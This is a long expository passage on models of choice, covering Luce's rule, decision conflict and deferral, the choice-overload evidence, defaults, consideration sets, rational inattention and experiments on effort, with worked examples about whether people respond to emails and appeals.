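A model with context effects can predict better for other reasons. In data on London travel, DeepHalo raised the typical probability from 42 to 53 percent, but a flexible model without context effects reached 51. Choice sets in travel data also differ from person to person, and someone who has the option of driving probably lives and shops in different places from someone who doesn't. A term for the presence of a car can therefore pick up differences between people, as in the commuter example, even if no one's utilities depend on the set. The experiments avoid this by assigning sets at random.

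### When the simple rule is good enough

Rieskamp and colleagues review most of the evidence against constant odds, but they also give the best defence of the simple rule. When options are about equally similar to one another and equally easy to compare, violations are less common and "simple scalable models should suffice". When options differ in similarity but none is clearly inferior, regularity will probably hold and a model such as mixed logit is enough. A model like decision field theory should be necessary only when some options are obviously poor.

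They concede that equally similar options are unusual in consumer choice, and Corrêa and colleagues' results with random questions are consistent with this. Pictures drawn at random differ in how much they resemble each other, and the odds did not stay constant even though the questions weren't designed to make them change. But a change from 50–50 to 57–43 is small enough to ignore for many purposes. For example, an analyst deciding which of two appeals to send would usually make the same decision with or without it.

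Miscounting near-duplicates is probably the most serious error in predicting whether someone acts, since it can change the predicted response rate by 10 points or more, as in the donation-button example. The same error arises when researchers infer people's goals from their choice of route and several routes are almost identical. Nested logit can correct it while keeping utilities fixed. Decoys are a more fundamental problem in theory, but their effect on absolute shares is weak on average and may vanish when people see or taste the options. None of the three standard effects covers cases where extra options make people put off choosing.

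## Why more options can lead people to do nothing

If doing nothing has a fixed value, Luce's rule implies that adding another way to respond always makes people more likely to act. The odds of acting are V/v₀, where V is the summed value of the responses already on offer and v₀ is the value of doing nothing. Adding a response with value w raises the odds to (V + w)/v₀, because w is always positive.

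Changing the noise distribution can't explain why an extra response makes people do nothing more often, just as it can't explain why a decoy raises its target's share. Both effects violate regularity, because a new option raises the share of an existing one, which here is doing nothing.

Several famous experiments reported that giving people more options can lead them to do nothing. Larger attempts to repeat some of these experiments have mostly failed, so it matters how much of the original evidence remains.

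### Two good products and the option to wait

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people put off decisions when the options conflict, with each one better in some respect. In their best-known experiment, people imagined passing a shop holding a one-day sale. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) gives the results. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player at a low price, 66 percent said they would buy it and 34 percent said they would wait. When it also offered a more sophisticated and more expensive Aiwa, 27 percent chose each player and 46 percent chose to wait.

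In the first result, the odds of buying the Sony were about 1.9 to 1. The Aiwa was just as popular, so under Luce's rule, adding it should have doubled the odds of buying something and cut the share of people who waited to about 20 percent.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, argued that people put off choosing because they are uncertain which option is best, however many trade-offs there are between the options. In the first study, 190 students imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and a shaver. In each category, some saw one attractive product, some saw it alongside another that a separate group had rated about equally attractive, and some saw it alongside a clearly inferior one. All could decline to choose, either to get more information or to look for other products.

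The second study, with 300 students, dealt with an obvious objection. Two good offers in one shop might suggest that other shops have good offers too, and then waiting really is worth more. Dhar therefore showed everyone the same five products first, and only then told them which one or two the first shop had in stock. The results barely changed. Averaged over the four categories, these were the shares who didn't buy:

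| | One product | Equally attractive one added | Inferior one added | Luce's prediction for two equal products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 41% | 52% | 28% | 26% |
| Study 2 | 36% | 47% | 18% | 22% |

Whether the two attractive products differed on two features or four made no reliable difference, which counts against the idea that people were avoiding difficult trade-offs. The inferior product is also a problem for Luce's rule. Hardly anyone wanted it, so under the rule, adding it should have only slightly lowered the share of people who didn't buy. In the second study, the better product's share rose from about 65 to 74 percent, which is the attraction effect again, this time at the expense of buying nothing.

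Dhar also had 30 students think aloud. Those who put off a choice between two attractive products voiced nearly equal numbers of favourable thoughts about each (2.6 and 2.4 on average), while those who chose voiced 2.6 about the product they took and 1.4 about the other. In a fourth study, everyone saw the same pairs of products, but half of the students first rated how each feature affected their preference. Rating the features made the two products seem closer in attractiveness and raised deferral by 17 points.

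Waiting differs from declining because a shopper who waits may still buy, and none of these studies followed people to see whether they did. For an email or a request, the difference may not matter much, since people forget many of the messages they mean to answer later.

### Physicians and a second drug

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, found the same pattern among professionals. They mailed a description of a patient with osteoarthritis to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. When there was one drug available, 72 percent prescribed it, but only 53 percent prescribed either drug when there were two. Luce's rule predicts 84 percent if the second drug was as appealing as the first, and 72 percent even if the second drug was useless. Neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery showed similar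 discrepancies, as did 41 legislators deciding about hospital closures.

Thirty years later, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. They gave two cases to 402 American physicians. One was an updated version of the 1995 case, in which a patient with hip pain was about to see a surgeon and the physician could also start a new anti-inflammatory drug. When one drug was available, 57.5 percent started it, and when two were available, 67.8 percent started one of them. In the other case, a patient with back pain had asked for more of an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When the alert listed one alternative, 30.5 percent switched, compared with 56.4 percent when it listed two or more.

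The second case also allows a rough test of how the number of options matters. If 30.5 percent of physicians switch when there is one alternative, and the drugs are equally good, Luce's rule predicts that 47, 57 and 64 percent will switch with two, three and four alternatives. The observed rates were 55, 59 and 55 percent. Each of these groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so the rates are compatible with the rule, but they also fit the idea that physicians treated the drugs as a single alternative to the opioid. A longer list might also have looked like a stronger recommendation.

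The new trial doesn't show that the 1995 result was a fluke, because practice has changed and physicians now know more about treating arthritic hips. But an attempt in 2006 had also failed to reproduce it, and broader tests of decision conflict cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023), by Ioannis Evangelidis, Jonathan Levav and Itamar Simonson, reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants. They compared one option with two, conflicting options with sets where one option dominates, and easy trade-offs with difficult ones. The replications averaged more than 600 participants, compared with about 50 in each group of Dhar's first study, so they should carry more weight than the originals. An analyst has no good reason to assume that a second attractive option will generally make people put off choosing.

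### Jam displays

Choice overload is the related claim that a large number of options can itself lead people to do nothing. It became famous through an experiment that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who came to the table a coupon for $1 off.

A display of 24 jams attracted more shoppers than a display of 6 but sold less jam. According to sive.rs' *Customers given too many choices are 10x less likely to buy*, 60 percent of shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3 percent bought jam at the larger display and 30 percent at the smaller one. That works out to about 2 buyers for every 100 passers-by with 24 jams and 12 with 6.

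Keeping the stages apart matters because the two displays may have attracted different people. A large display might attract more shoppers who are only curious, which would lower the rate of buying without any overload, but this can't explain much of the gap. If none of the extra people who stopped at the large display would ever buy, the same 12 buyers would be spread over 60 people instead of 40, and the rate would have fallen from 30 percent to 20 percent rather than to the observed 3 percent.

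In another of their experiments, students picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30 and could then take their payment as a box of chocolates or as money. Of those who picked from 6, 48 percent took the chocolates, compared with 12 percent of those who picked from 30. Both groups faced the same final choice, so they must have differed in how much they wanted the chocolates.

### An average effect near zero

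Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. A typical experiment compared 6 options with 24 or 30, and measured either whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). The effect in the jam study was 0.77, but when Scheibehenne repeated that study with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket, the effect was 0.02.

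The experiments' results varied more than chance would produce. Dropping the six highest and six lowest effects removed most of the excess variation and left the average at zero, so much of the excess came from a few extreme results in both directions. In four comparisons where people chose among charities, three effects leaned towards more choosing with the larger set and one towards less. People who already knew what they liked did better with larger sets. Journal articles reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts, and later studies found less of it than earlier ones, as one would expect if surprising early results had been easier to publish.

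An average effect of zero is evidence against choice overload, but also against Luce's rule. Suppose 30 percent of people buy when they see 6 products. If a display of 24 has the same average value per product, Luce's rule predicts that 63 percent will buy. That would be an effect of about −0.8 on the meta-analysis's scale, far outside the confidence interval. (The interval covers satisfaction too, but Scheibehenne and colleagues found no difference between experiments that measured satisfaction and those that measured choice.) The effect could be zero without extra options putting anyone off. The additional jams may be near-copies of the ones already there, as in a nested logit, or people may look at only a few jams however many are on display.

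In 2015, however, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued from 99 observations that overload is real but depends on how complex the set is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they mean to choose or only to browse. On this view, the average is close to zero because it mixes situations that produce overload with situations where more choice helps. Sets with one dominant option, as in Dhar's studies, are among the situations where more choice helps.

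*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) reports that even the meta-analyses disagree. A 2018 analysis by Blakeley McShane and Böckenholt supported the four conditions, but in 2014 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons had been sceptical. Their method uses only the p-values of significant results. Real effects produce many very small p-values, while selective reporting tends to produce results that only just pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Dividing the data by condition doesn't avoid the problem of selective reporting, because researchers can also choose which conditions to report.

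Zhang and Xu defend choice overload indirectly. If satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and the peak comes at a larger number for people who know the product well, then experiments that compare set sizes on either side of the peak will sometimes favour the smaller set and sometimes the larger one. Experiments with sizes far from the peak will give more uniform results. Results should therefore vary most at intermediate sizes. Zhang and Xu report that pattern in the literature and show that, under their assumptions, it could not arise if satisfaction only rose or only fell with the number of options.

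The argument infers the shape of a curve from experiments that mostly measured only two points on it, and many of them measured the same two. Few studies have traced the curve directly. Shah and Wolford did so by offering people between 2 and 20 pens in steps of two, but they had only 80 participants, or about 8 for each number of pens. The location of the peak also seems to vary a lot. UCLA Anderson Review describes a large field experiment in which motivated browsers were most likely to buy when shown just two items.

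### Giving inaction a value that depends on the set

If conflict does sometimes make people put off choosing, a small change to Luce's rule can describe it. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, keeps a fixed value for each way of acting and lets the value of doing nothing, D(A), change with the set:

p(a, A) = v(a) / (Σ v(b) + D(A)), with the sum over the ways of acting in A.

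The odds between two ways of acting still don't depend on the rest of the set, and only the odds of acting at all can change. If the Sony in the CD player experiment has a value of 1, waiting has a value of 0.34/0.66, or 0.52, when the Sony is offered alone, and 0.46/0.27, or 1.70, when the Aiwa is also offered.

Without further restrictions, this formula can fit any rate of inaction, since D(A) can be whatever the data require. Gerasimou's *power logit* removes that freedom by deriving D(A) from the options themselves. Each way of acting has a strength s, and

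p(a, A) = (s(a) / Σ s(b))ᵏ, where k is at least 1.

When k is 1, the formula is Luce's rule with no option of doing nothing. When k is 2, it describes someone who looks over the options twice, say in the morning and in the evening, and defers unless the same option seems best both times. The formula assumes that the two looks are independent, which Gerasimou admits is demanding.

In this case, the denominator is the square of the summed strengths, which equals the sum of their squares plus twice the sum of the products of all pairs. The squares are the values of acting, so D(A) is the part that comes from pairs. For two options with strengths of 1, D(A) is 2, and the person takes each option a quarter of the time and defers half the time. With three such options, they defer two thirds of the time.

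Adding options doesn't always increase deferral. Gerasimou gives an example in which it rises and then falls, again with k equal to 2:

| Strengths of the options | Probability of deferring |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 2% |
| 10, 9.9 and 0.1 | 51% |
| 100, 10, 9.9 and 0.1 | 29% |

The option with a strength of 9.9 is about as strong as the best one, so the two looks often disagree. The option with a strength of 100 is then much stronger than all the others, so most of the disagreement disappears. This would explain why a large assortment with one outstanding product doesn't put people off.

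However, the model assumes that people always accept a lone option, because Gerasimou wants to separate deferral caused by difficulty from deferral caused by dislike. But 34 percent of people passed up the lone Sony, and 28 percent of Redelmeier and Shafir's physicians passed up the lone drug. The assumption also implies that adding a second option always increases deferral, even if the option is inferior, whereas in Dhar's studies an inferior product sharply reduced it. And adding an option can never increase the share of an attractive one, so the model cannot account for decoys.

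Gerasimou tested the model on 58 people who had rated 100 popular films and then, for each of 100 pairs of those films, either chose one or deferred. An ordinary logit that gave deferring a fixed value fit best in 75 of the pairs, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The power logit and its k = 2 version fit best in 18. The power logit correctly predicted 42 percent of the individual choices it was fitted to, compared with 36 percent for the ordinary logit. But when the models predicted each pair from the other 99, the ordinary logit did better in 68 pairs and the power logit in 17.

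The power logit did relatively better when people liked both films, which is expected if liking both removes one reason to defer and leaves the other, difficulty. But the fixed value still did better in most of those pairs. People seem to have passed on films mainly because they didn't want to see them, which fits the simplest relative-utility account.

### Poor discrimination and limited attention

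In another family of models, overload can arise because people first narrow the set of options. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* introduces the *general threshold Luce model*, in which a person drops every option that falls short of the best one by more than some threshold, then applies Luce's ratio to the rest. This threshold can change with the set, whereas Horan's threshold rules screen each option based on its own fixed range of utilities.

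Suppose answering a message is worth 10, ignoring it is worth 7, and the threshold is 2. The person rules out ignoring it and always answers. Now add a second way to answer, worth 9. If the longer list makes it harder to tell good options from mediocre ones, the threshold might rise to 4. All three options then pass the screen, and if the person chooses among them in proportion to their worth, they ignore the message 7/26 (27 percent) of the time. The extra option makes them worse off because ignoring the message is worse than either answer.

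The paper uses the term "choice overload" only for violations of regularity that harm the person in this way. It proves that, within the model, overload can occur if and only if some option passes the screen in a larger set but not in a smaller one, as ignoring does here, so the cause must be poor discrimination.

Limited attention can also lead someone to ignore the message, but it produces a different pattern of choices. Suppose a person always answers when there is only one way to do it, but sometimes overlooks that answer in a long list and ignores the message instead. This person keeps the answer and drops ignoring when the list is short, and does the reverse when it is long. With poor discrimination, a better option never drops out while a worse one stays in, so no single ranking of the options is consistent with both choices. The threshold model therefore cannot describe this person,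 and the paper shows that, of the two explanations, only limited attention remains.

The test is elegant but difficult to use, because it depends on which options a person never chooses. In the experiments on deferral, every option was chosen by some people, and in every condition some people waited. If such data are treated as the choices of one typical person, the model reduces to Luce's rule, as Horan's threshold rules did with Busemeyer's results, and no longer allows for overload. To apply the test properly, researchers would need many choices by the same person from both short and long lists, and a way to distinguish an option that the person never takes from one they take one time in fifty.

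### When doing nothing is itself a choice of outcome

A default is the outcome that people get if they don't act, and whoever designs the choice often decides what it is. If people cared only about outcomes, changing the default would make no difference beyond the small effort of switching.

In 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Two groups were given a default that they could change with a single click. When the default was not to be a donor, 42 percent chose to become one, and when the default was to be a donor, 82 percent stayed one. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent of them chose to donate.

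Defaults generally seem to matter, but how much is less clear. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise a 50 percent rate to about 77 percent. The effect was larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. That average is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in a larger collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or incentives. The average effect of all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive about whether the average differed from zero, but the results varied so much that some defaults could still have large effects.

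Softmax can account for a default by adding a bonus to the utility of the outcome that follows from doing nothing. The simplest version uses the same bonus for both outcomes. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, the log-odds of donating were −0.32 with one default and 1.52 with the other, so the bonus would be 0.92 and the log-odds without a default would be halfway between, at 0.60. That predicts that 65 percent of the group without a default would donate, but 79 percent did. The default of not donating seems to have reduced donation much more than the default of donating increased it, perhaps because most people wanted to donate anyway. But each group had only about 50 people, so the 79 percent could easily be off by ten points.

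## Noticing the input and considering a response

Someone who never opens an email has not judged its contents worthless. A one-stage softmax still treats this person just like someone who read the email and decided against acting, because both did nothing. The simplest repair adds a stage before the choice:

P(act) = P(notice) × P(act given notice).

Suppose 30 percent of recipients notice an appeal and 80 percent of those act on it, so 24 percent of all recipients act. An analyst who fits a one-stage softmax gets log-odds of acting of −1.15 and concludes that acting is worse than doing nothing. Among the recipients who noticed the appeal, the log-odds are +1.39, so acting is the better option for most of them.

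The error gets worse when the analyst predicts the effect of a change. Suppose β is 1 and the sender raises the utility of acting by one unit. The one-stage model predicts that the response rate will rise from 24 to 46 percent. In the two-stage model, the rate among people who notice rises from 80 to 92 percent, which lifts the overall rate only to 27 percent. Better rewards cannot lift the overall rate above 30 percent, the share of people who notice, unless they also draw attention, for instance if the sender mentions them in the subject line. Doubling that share would raise the overall rate to 48 percent with no change in the reward.

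### Telling inattention from low utility

A single response rate can't separate the two stages. We would see a rate of 24 percent if everyone noticed the appeal and 24 percent acted, or if 24 percent noticed it and all of them acted. Testing a wide range of rewards helps, because a response rate that levels off at 30 percent as the reward rises suggests that the other 70 percent didn't notice the appeal. But some of them may have noticed it and disliked the charity so much that no reward would move them. Records of who opened the email are better evidence, although people sometimes open messages without taking them in.

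Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, point to two methods that economists use when they have no such records. One uses something that changes attention but not utility, such as the time of day an email arrives. In the two-stage model, more attention multiplies the response rate by the same factor at every level of reward, whereas in a one-stage softmax, a change in utility adds the same amount to the log-odds at every level. Suppose the response rate is 12 percent with a small reward and 24 percent with a large one, and a better sending time raises the first to 18 percent. The second should then rise to 36 percent if the change is in attention and to 34 percent if it is in utility. Detecting that difference would take thousands of recipients. The method works much better when response rates are high, because the two predictions are then further apart.

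The other method uses a symmetry in softmax. If slightly improving one appeal reduces another's share of responses, the same improvement to the second appeal must reduce the first's share by the same amount. This symmetry generally fails if improving an appeal also makes people more likely to notice it. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2020) gives conditions under which choices among risky options reveal both people's aversion to risk and which options they consider, including some cases where what people consider depends on their preferences.

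### A fixed chance of noticing each option

A person's consideration set contains the options they actually notice and weigh. In the model that Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, proposed, the person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and takes the best one they notice. If they notice nothing, they do nothing. So

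p(a, A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)), with the product over every b in A that the person prefers to a.

All the randomness comes from attention. Suppose someone prefers a local charity's appeal to a national one, but notices the local appeal 30 percent of the time and the national one 50 percent of the time:

| | Local appeal | National appeal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local appeal alone | 30% | not sent | 70% |
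| National appeal alone | not sent | 50% | 50% |
| Both, fixed attention | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Both, Luce's rule | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Withdrawing the local appeal raises the national one from 35 to 50 percent, while withdrawing the national appeal leaves the local one at 30 percent. This asymmetry shows that the person prefers the local appeal, even though they answer it less often. Manzini and Mariotti prove that only this model makes the effects of removing an option both asymmetric in this way and independent of the other options in the set. They also prove that choice data uniquely determine the preferences and the attention probabilities.

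That result solves the analyst's problem only by assuming that a person who notices a lone appeal always answers it. Under that assumption, a response rate of 24 percent means that 24 percent noticed. If the analyst puts a softmax in the second stage, so that people can notice an appeal and turn it down, the response rate to a lone appeal no longer shows how many people noticed it.

*Consider or Choose?* (2023) relies even more on attention to explain choice. In its model, customers form a consideration set at random and then pick from it with equal probability, always preferring any product in it to buying nothing. In one example, 10 percent of customers consider products 1, 3 and 5, 60 percent consider 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 30 percent consider 3, 4 and 5. If a shop stocks only products 1 and 3, product 1 sells to 5 percent of customers and product 3 to 95 percent. Adding product 2 leaves product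 1 at 5 percent but cuts product 3 to 65 percent, so the ratio of product 3's sales to product 1's falls from 19 to 13. Attention alone can therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### Luce's rule inside a consideration set

Other models, like Horan's threshold rules, apply Luce's formula only to a subset C(A) of the options in A:

p(a, A) = v(a) / Σ v(b) if a is in C(A), with the sum over every b in C(A), and zero otherwise.

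Ahumada and Ülkü (2018), in *Luce rule with limited consideration*, and Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, developed this version to deal with options that people never choose. In Echenique and Saito's example, Alice usually chooses wine over beer and sometimes chooses soda over beer, but never chooses soda when she could have wine. Under Luce's original rule, soda must then have a value of zero, so she could never choose it over beer either. With consideration sets, soda keeps a positive value but is not considered when wine is available.

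The formula alone doesn't limit which options drop out. Echenique and Saito show that it is equivalent to the cycle condition described earlier for Luce's rule, applied only where people sometimes choose the options being compared. They then add assumptions, such as that one option can dominate another and that removing a dominated option changes nothing.

These models can violate regularity because a new option can screen out a rival. Suppose beer and soda have equal values, and adding a wine with a quarter of beer's value removes soda from consideration. Beer's share then rises from 50 to 80 percent. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* proves that regularity holds for every possible set of values only if the options that survive the first stage are always the top ones in some consistent ranking. This example fails that condition because soda survives alongside beer but not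 when the wine is added.

The set C(A) is easy to find in ideal data because it contains exactly the options that a person sometimes chooses from A. But those data don't show why the other options are never chosen. Alice may not think of soda when wine is available, or she may think of it and always prefer wine. Echenique and Saito mostly treat an absent option as dominated, and mention inattention as another interpretation. A more serious limitation is that C(A) is fixed for each set. If someone notices an appeal 30 percent of the time, they sometimes answer it and sometimes don't, so both options belong to C(A). The model then reduces to Luce's rule, with the same problematic log-odds of −1.15. Random consideration sets suit this case better than fixed ones, which suit options that people always ignore.

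### Options that bring one another to mind

Independent noticing is often unrealistic, because seeing one option can make a person think of another. Li and colleagues add a network of such associations to Manzini and Mariotti's model. A person notices some options at random, adds everything those options bring to mind, and then chooses the best available one. Their motivating example is the Xiaomi SU7, an electric car that looks much like a Porsche Taycan. Publicity about the resemblance could lead wealthy buyers to think of the Porsche, which might explain why Porsche seemed unconcerned.

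Suppose people notice a good offer 30 percent of the time and a worse version of it 20 percent of the time, and noticing either one brings the other to mind. Alone, the good offer gets 30 percent of the choices. With the worse version beside it, it gets 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent. This is an attraction effect, and it violates regularity. The good offer still gets 44 percent if the worse version is on display but sold out, so unavailable options can affect choices, as the out-of-stock batteries did in Simonson's experiment.

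The sold-out option also separates attention from preference more cleanly. If an option stays on display but people can no longer choose it, they should still notice the same options. Any option whose share rises must therefore be one that people like less than the option they lost. Li and colleagues suggest getting such data from vending machines and online shops, where products often remain visible after they run out.

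The model is less convincing as an explanation of the laboratory effects, though. People comparing two or three products on one page presumably notice all of them. The network can also fit opposite results. A link from the decoy to the option it resembles produces attraction, while a link to the other option produces repulsion, in which the decoy helps the rival. Unless we have evidence of the links other than the choices themselves, the model doesn't predict which effect will occur.

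People can also attend to features instead of options. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, compare two rules for combining attention across features. In their example, a person attends to one feature with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9. Option x is best on the first feature, y is best on the second, and z is worst on both. Under their multiplicative rule, attention to a feature raises an option's probability only if the option ranks first on that feature, and lowers it otherwise. The probabilities of choosing x, y and z are then 0.03, 0.18 and 0.01, so the person does nothing 78 percent of the time. An additive rule, which averages over features and gives credit for every rank, yields 0.30, 0.325 and 0.125, so the person does nothing 25 percent of the time.

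The multiplicative rule implies that people fail to choose more often when there are more features to consider. If each of ten features has a 0.9 probability of getting attention, even an option that is best on all ten is chosen only 35 percent of the time. Basu Mallik and colleagues interpret this as mental overload. But the rule also implies that someone who paid full attention to both features in the example would never choose anything, since x and y are each worse on one of them. That seems too strong, because people who study two conflicting features carefully often choose an option.

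### Deriving a logit from costly information

All these models take what people notice as given. Rational inattention assumes instead that people decide how much to find out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study someone who knows what the options are but not exactly what each is worth. Before choosing, the person can ask any questions they like, but loses λ in utility for each unit by which the answers are expected to reduce their uncertainty, measured by entropy. This is roughly a fixed loss per yes-or-no question.

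Write π(s) for the probability that the person initially gives to state s of the world, and u(a, s) for the utility of option a in that state. Paying for information that doesn't affect the choice is wasteful, so the person's plan reduces to the probability p(a|s) of taking each option in each state. They choose these probabilities to maximize

Σ π(s) Σ p(a|s) [u(a, s) − λ ln(p(a|s)/q(a))], summing over states s and options a.

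Here q(a) = Σ π(s)p(a|s) is the overall probability of taking a, averaged over the states. The logarithm measures how closely the choice tracks the state, which is what the person has to pay for. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another in state s must not raise the total. The effects of the shift through q cancel out, so u(a, s) − λ ln(p(a|s)/q(a)) must be the same for every option that the person ever takes. Solving for p(a|s) gives

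p(a|s) = q(a) exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ q(b) exp(u(b, s)/λ).

This is softmax with β = 1/λ and an extra term, λ ln q(a), added to each option's utility to represent its prior attractiveness. The term has the same form as the default probabilities in Ortega and Braun's model, but here the probabilities follow from what the person believes and what information costs.

For example, suppose that answering an email is worth +1 if the email is good and −1 if it is bad, that ignoring it is worth 0, and that λ is 1. If half of all emails are good, q is 0.5 for both options and the formula is plain softmax, so the person answers 73 percent of the good ones and 27 percent of the bad ones. If only 30 percent are good, q for answering falls to 0.07, and the person answers 16 percent of the good ones and 3 percent of the bad ones. If fewer than about 27 percent are good, q for answering is zero, and the person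 ignores every email unread, including the good ones, because checking isn't worth the effort.

The formula reduces to ordinary softmax whenever q is equal across options. Matějka and McKay prove that this happens if the person can't tell the options apart before looking into them, as with several unfamiliar brands. This condition rarely holds for acting and doing nothing, since people usually have a good idea of what doing nothing involves. The justification for ordinary softmax is therefore weakest for the choice between responding to an input and ignoring it.

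### Where rational inattention breaks constant odds

For a fixed set of options and fixed beliefs, the odds between two options in a given state depend only on their utilities and their values of q. But adding an option can change every q, and then IIA fails. In the simplest case, the red and blue buses, a person who knows in advance that the buses are equivalent treats them as a single option, so adding the second bus doesn't make the person less likely to choose the car or train.

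Matějka and McKay also consider buses that are similar but not identical. Each of two buses is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and a train is always worth 0.5. If the buses are always both fast or both slow, the person takes the train half the time. If exactly one of the two is fast each time, the person never takes the train and attends only to which bus is faster. When information takes effort to get, they may ignore the train even if there is some chance that both buses are slow.

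Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which violates regularity. Suppose a safe option is worth 0.5, and a long shot is worth 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. If the state is unlikely enough, checking which state holds isn't worthwhile, and the person always takes the safe option. Adding a third option that brings a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other makes checking worthwhile. When the check points to the unlikely state, the person sometimes takes the long shot. Its probability has risen from zero, which is impossible in any model with fixed random utilities.

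The original model sometimes fails to give a single prediction. For example, it allows two equivalent buses to divide their riders in any proportion. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (Engh, 2026) finds another problem, using an insurance example. A person is unsure both how likely they are to fall ill and which of two contracts offers high coverage, but the original model predicts that they will behave exactly like someone who knows their own risk and is unsure only about the contracts. Engh assigns a separate cost to each kind of information and multiplies the softmax weights by a term for how common each kind of contract is. Whenever both kinds of information are costly, the prediction is unique, and people sometimes take bad contracts because those contracts are common.

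### Laboratory tests

In the main experiments on rational inattention, people see a screen of red and blue balls and choose an action whose payoff depends on how many are red. They have no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could always choose correctly. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, tested how errors respond to the stakes. With two equally likely states and a loss of c for choosing wrongly, the model predicts a correct choice with probability 1/(1 + exp(−c/λ)). Someone who is right 73 percent of the time should be right 88 percent of the time when the stakes double and 98 percent when they double again. Accuracy rose less than this. The formula is also a softmax with a fixed β, so the result counts against an ordinary softmax of these payoffs too.

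Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran four experiments of this kind. In one, which recreated the long-shot example, adding an option did raise the probability of choosing an old one. This result rules out the usual models in which attention is fixed and only utilities or perceptions are noisy. It also violates regularity without a decoy.

Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. The choices of 81 percent of people did not depart significantly from the general theory, in which people weigh the benefit of information against a cost of any form. Dean and Neligh admit that this test is undemanding. The entropy cost that leads to the logit formula did worse, because most people again adjusted too little to the reward.

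Entropy costs also imply that only payoffs matter, so telling 51 red balls from 50 should be no harder than telling 60 from 50 if the payoffs are the same. People were much better at telling 60 from 50. The best-fitting models made similar states harder to tell apart and allowed a weaker response to incentives. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people adjust their attention to the stakes, but not the entropy cost that Matějka and McKay need for their derivation.

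### Failing to look and deciding not to look

A person who ignores an email may have missed it or may have decided that opening it wasn't worth the trouble. Only the first case is an exception to the relative-utility account. In the second, opening the email is itself an action that takes effort, separate from the effort of responding, and has an expected benefit. The person doesn't open it because the relative utility of opening it is low.

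The two cases can look the same in the data. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that rational inattention produces consideration sets, since some options end up with a q of zero. In the email example, answering drops out of the set when fewer than 27 percent of emails are good. The theories differ more in what a person knows about the options they consider. *Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean, 2022) points out that consideration-set models treat an option as either fully understood or not examined at all. That suits a choice among many simple products better than a choice between a few complicated ones, where people may know a little about each.

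Changing what people expect from a sender can show whether they missed an email or deliberately ignored it. Suppose someone knows that a quarter of a sender's emails are good and, under the assumptions above, ignores them all. If the benefit of answering a good one doubles and the person learns this, rational inattention predicts that they will answer 74 percent of the good ones. If the emails instead go to a spam folder the person never checks, the answer rate stays at zero. Doubling the benefit of a single email, with no outward sign, has no effect in either case.

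The 74 percent is probably too high, given how weakly people responded to the stakes in the laboratory. Those experiments also put the balls directly in front of people, so they provide little evidence of how often people miss real messages. An analyst modeling email may need to combine both explanations, with some chance that the person sees the subject line and then a decision about whether the rest is worth reading.

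## How effort enters the decision

Acting on an email may take much more effort than reading it. The two-option model assumes that effort and benefit trade off at a fixed rate. Experiments have tested this assumption and a more basic one, that effort only makes an option worse.

### Choosing between work and an easier reward

In a typical experiment, people try a task at several levels of difficulty and then choose which rewards they would do it for. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017) gave 34 people a physical and a mental task. In the physical task, people squeezed a handle at up to a third of their maximum strength. In the mental task, they watched for a target number while switching their attention between two streams of characters one to six times. Every round lasted 14 seconds, whatever its difficulty.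 People then chose between the easiest level for one credit and a harder level for 2 to 10 credits, knowing that they would have to carry out ten of their choices, picked at random.

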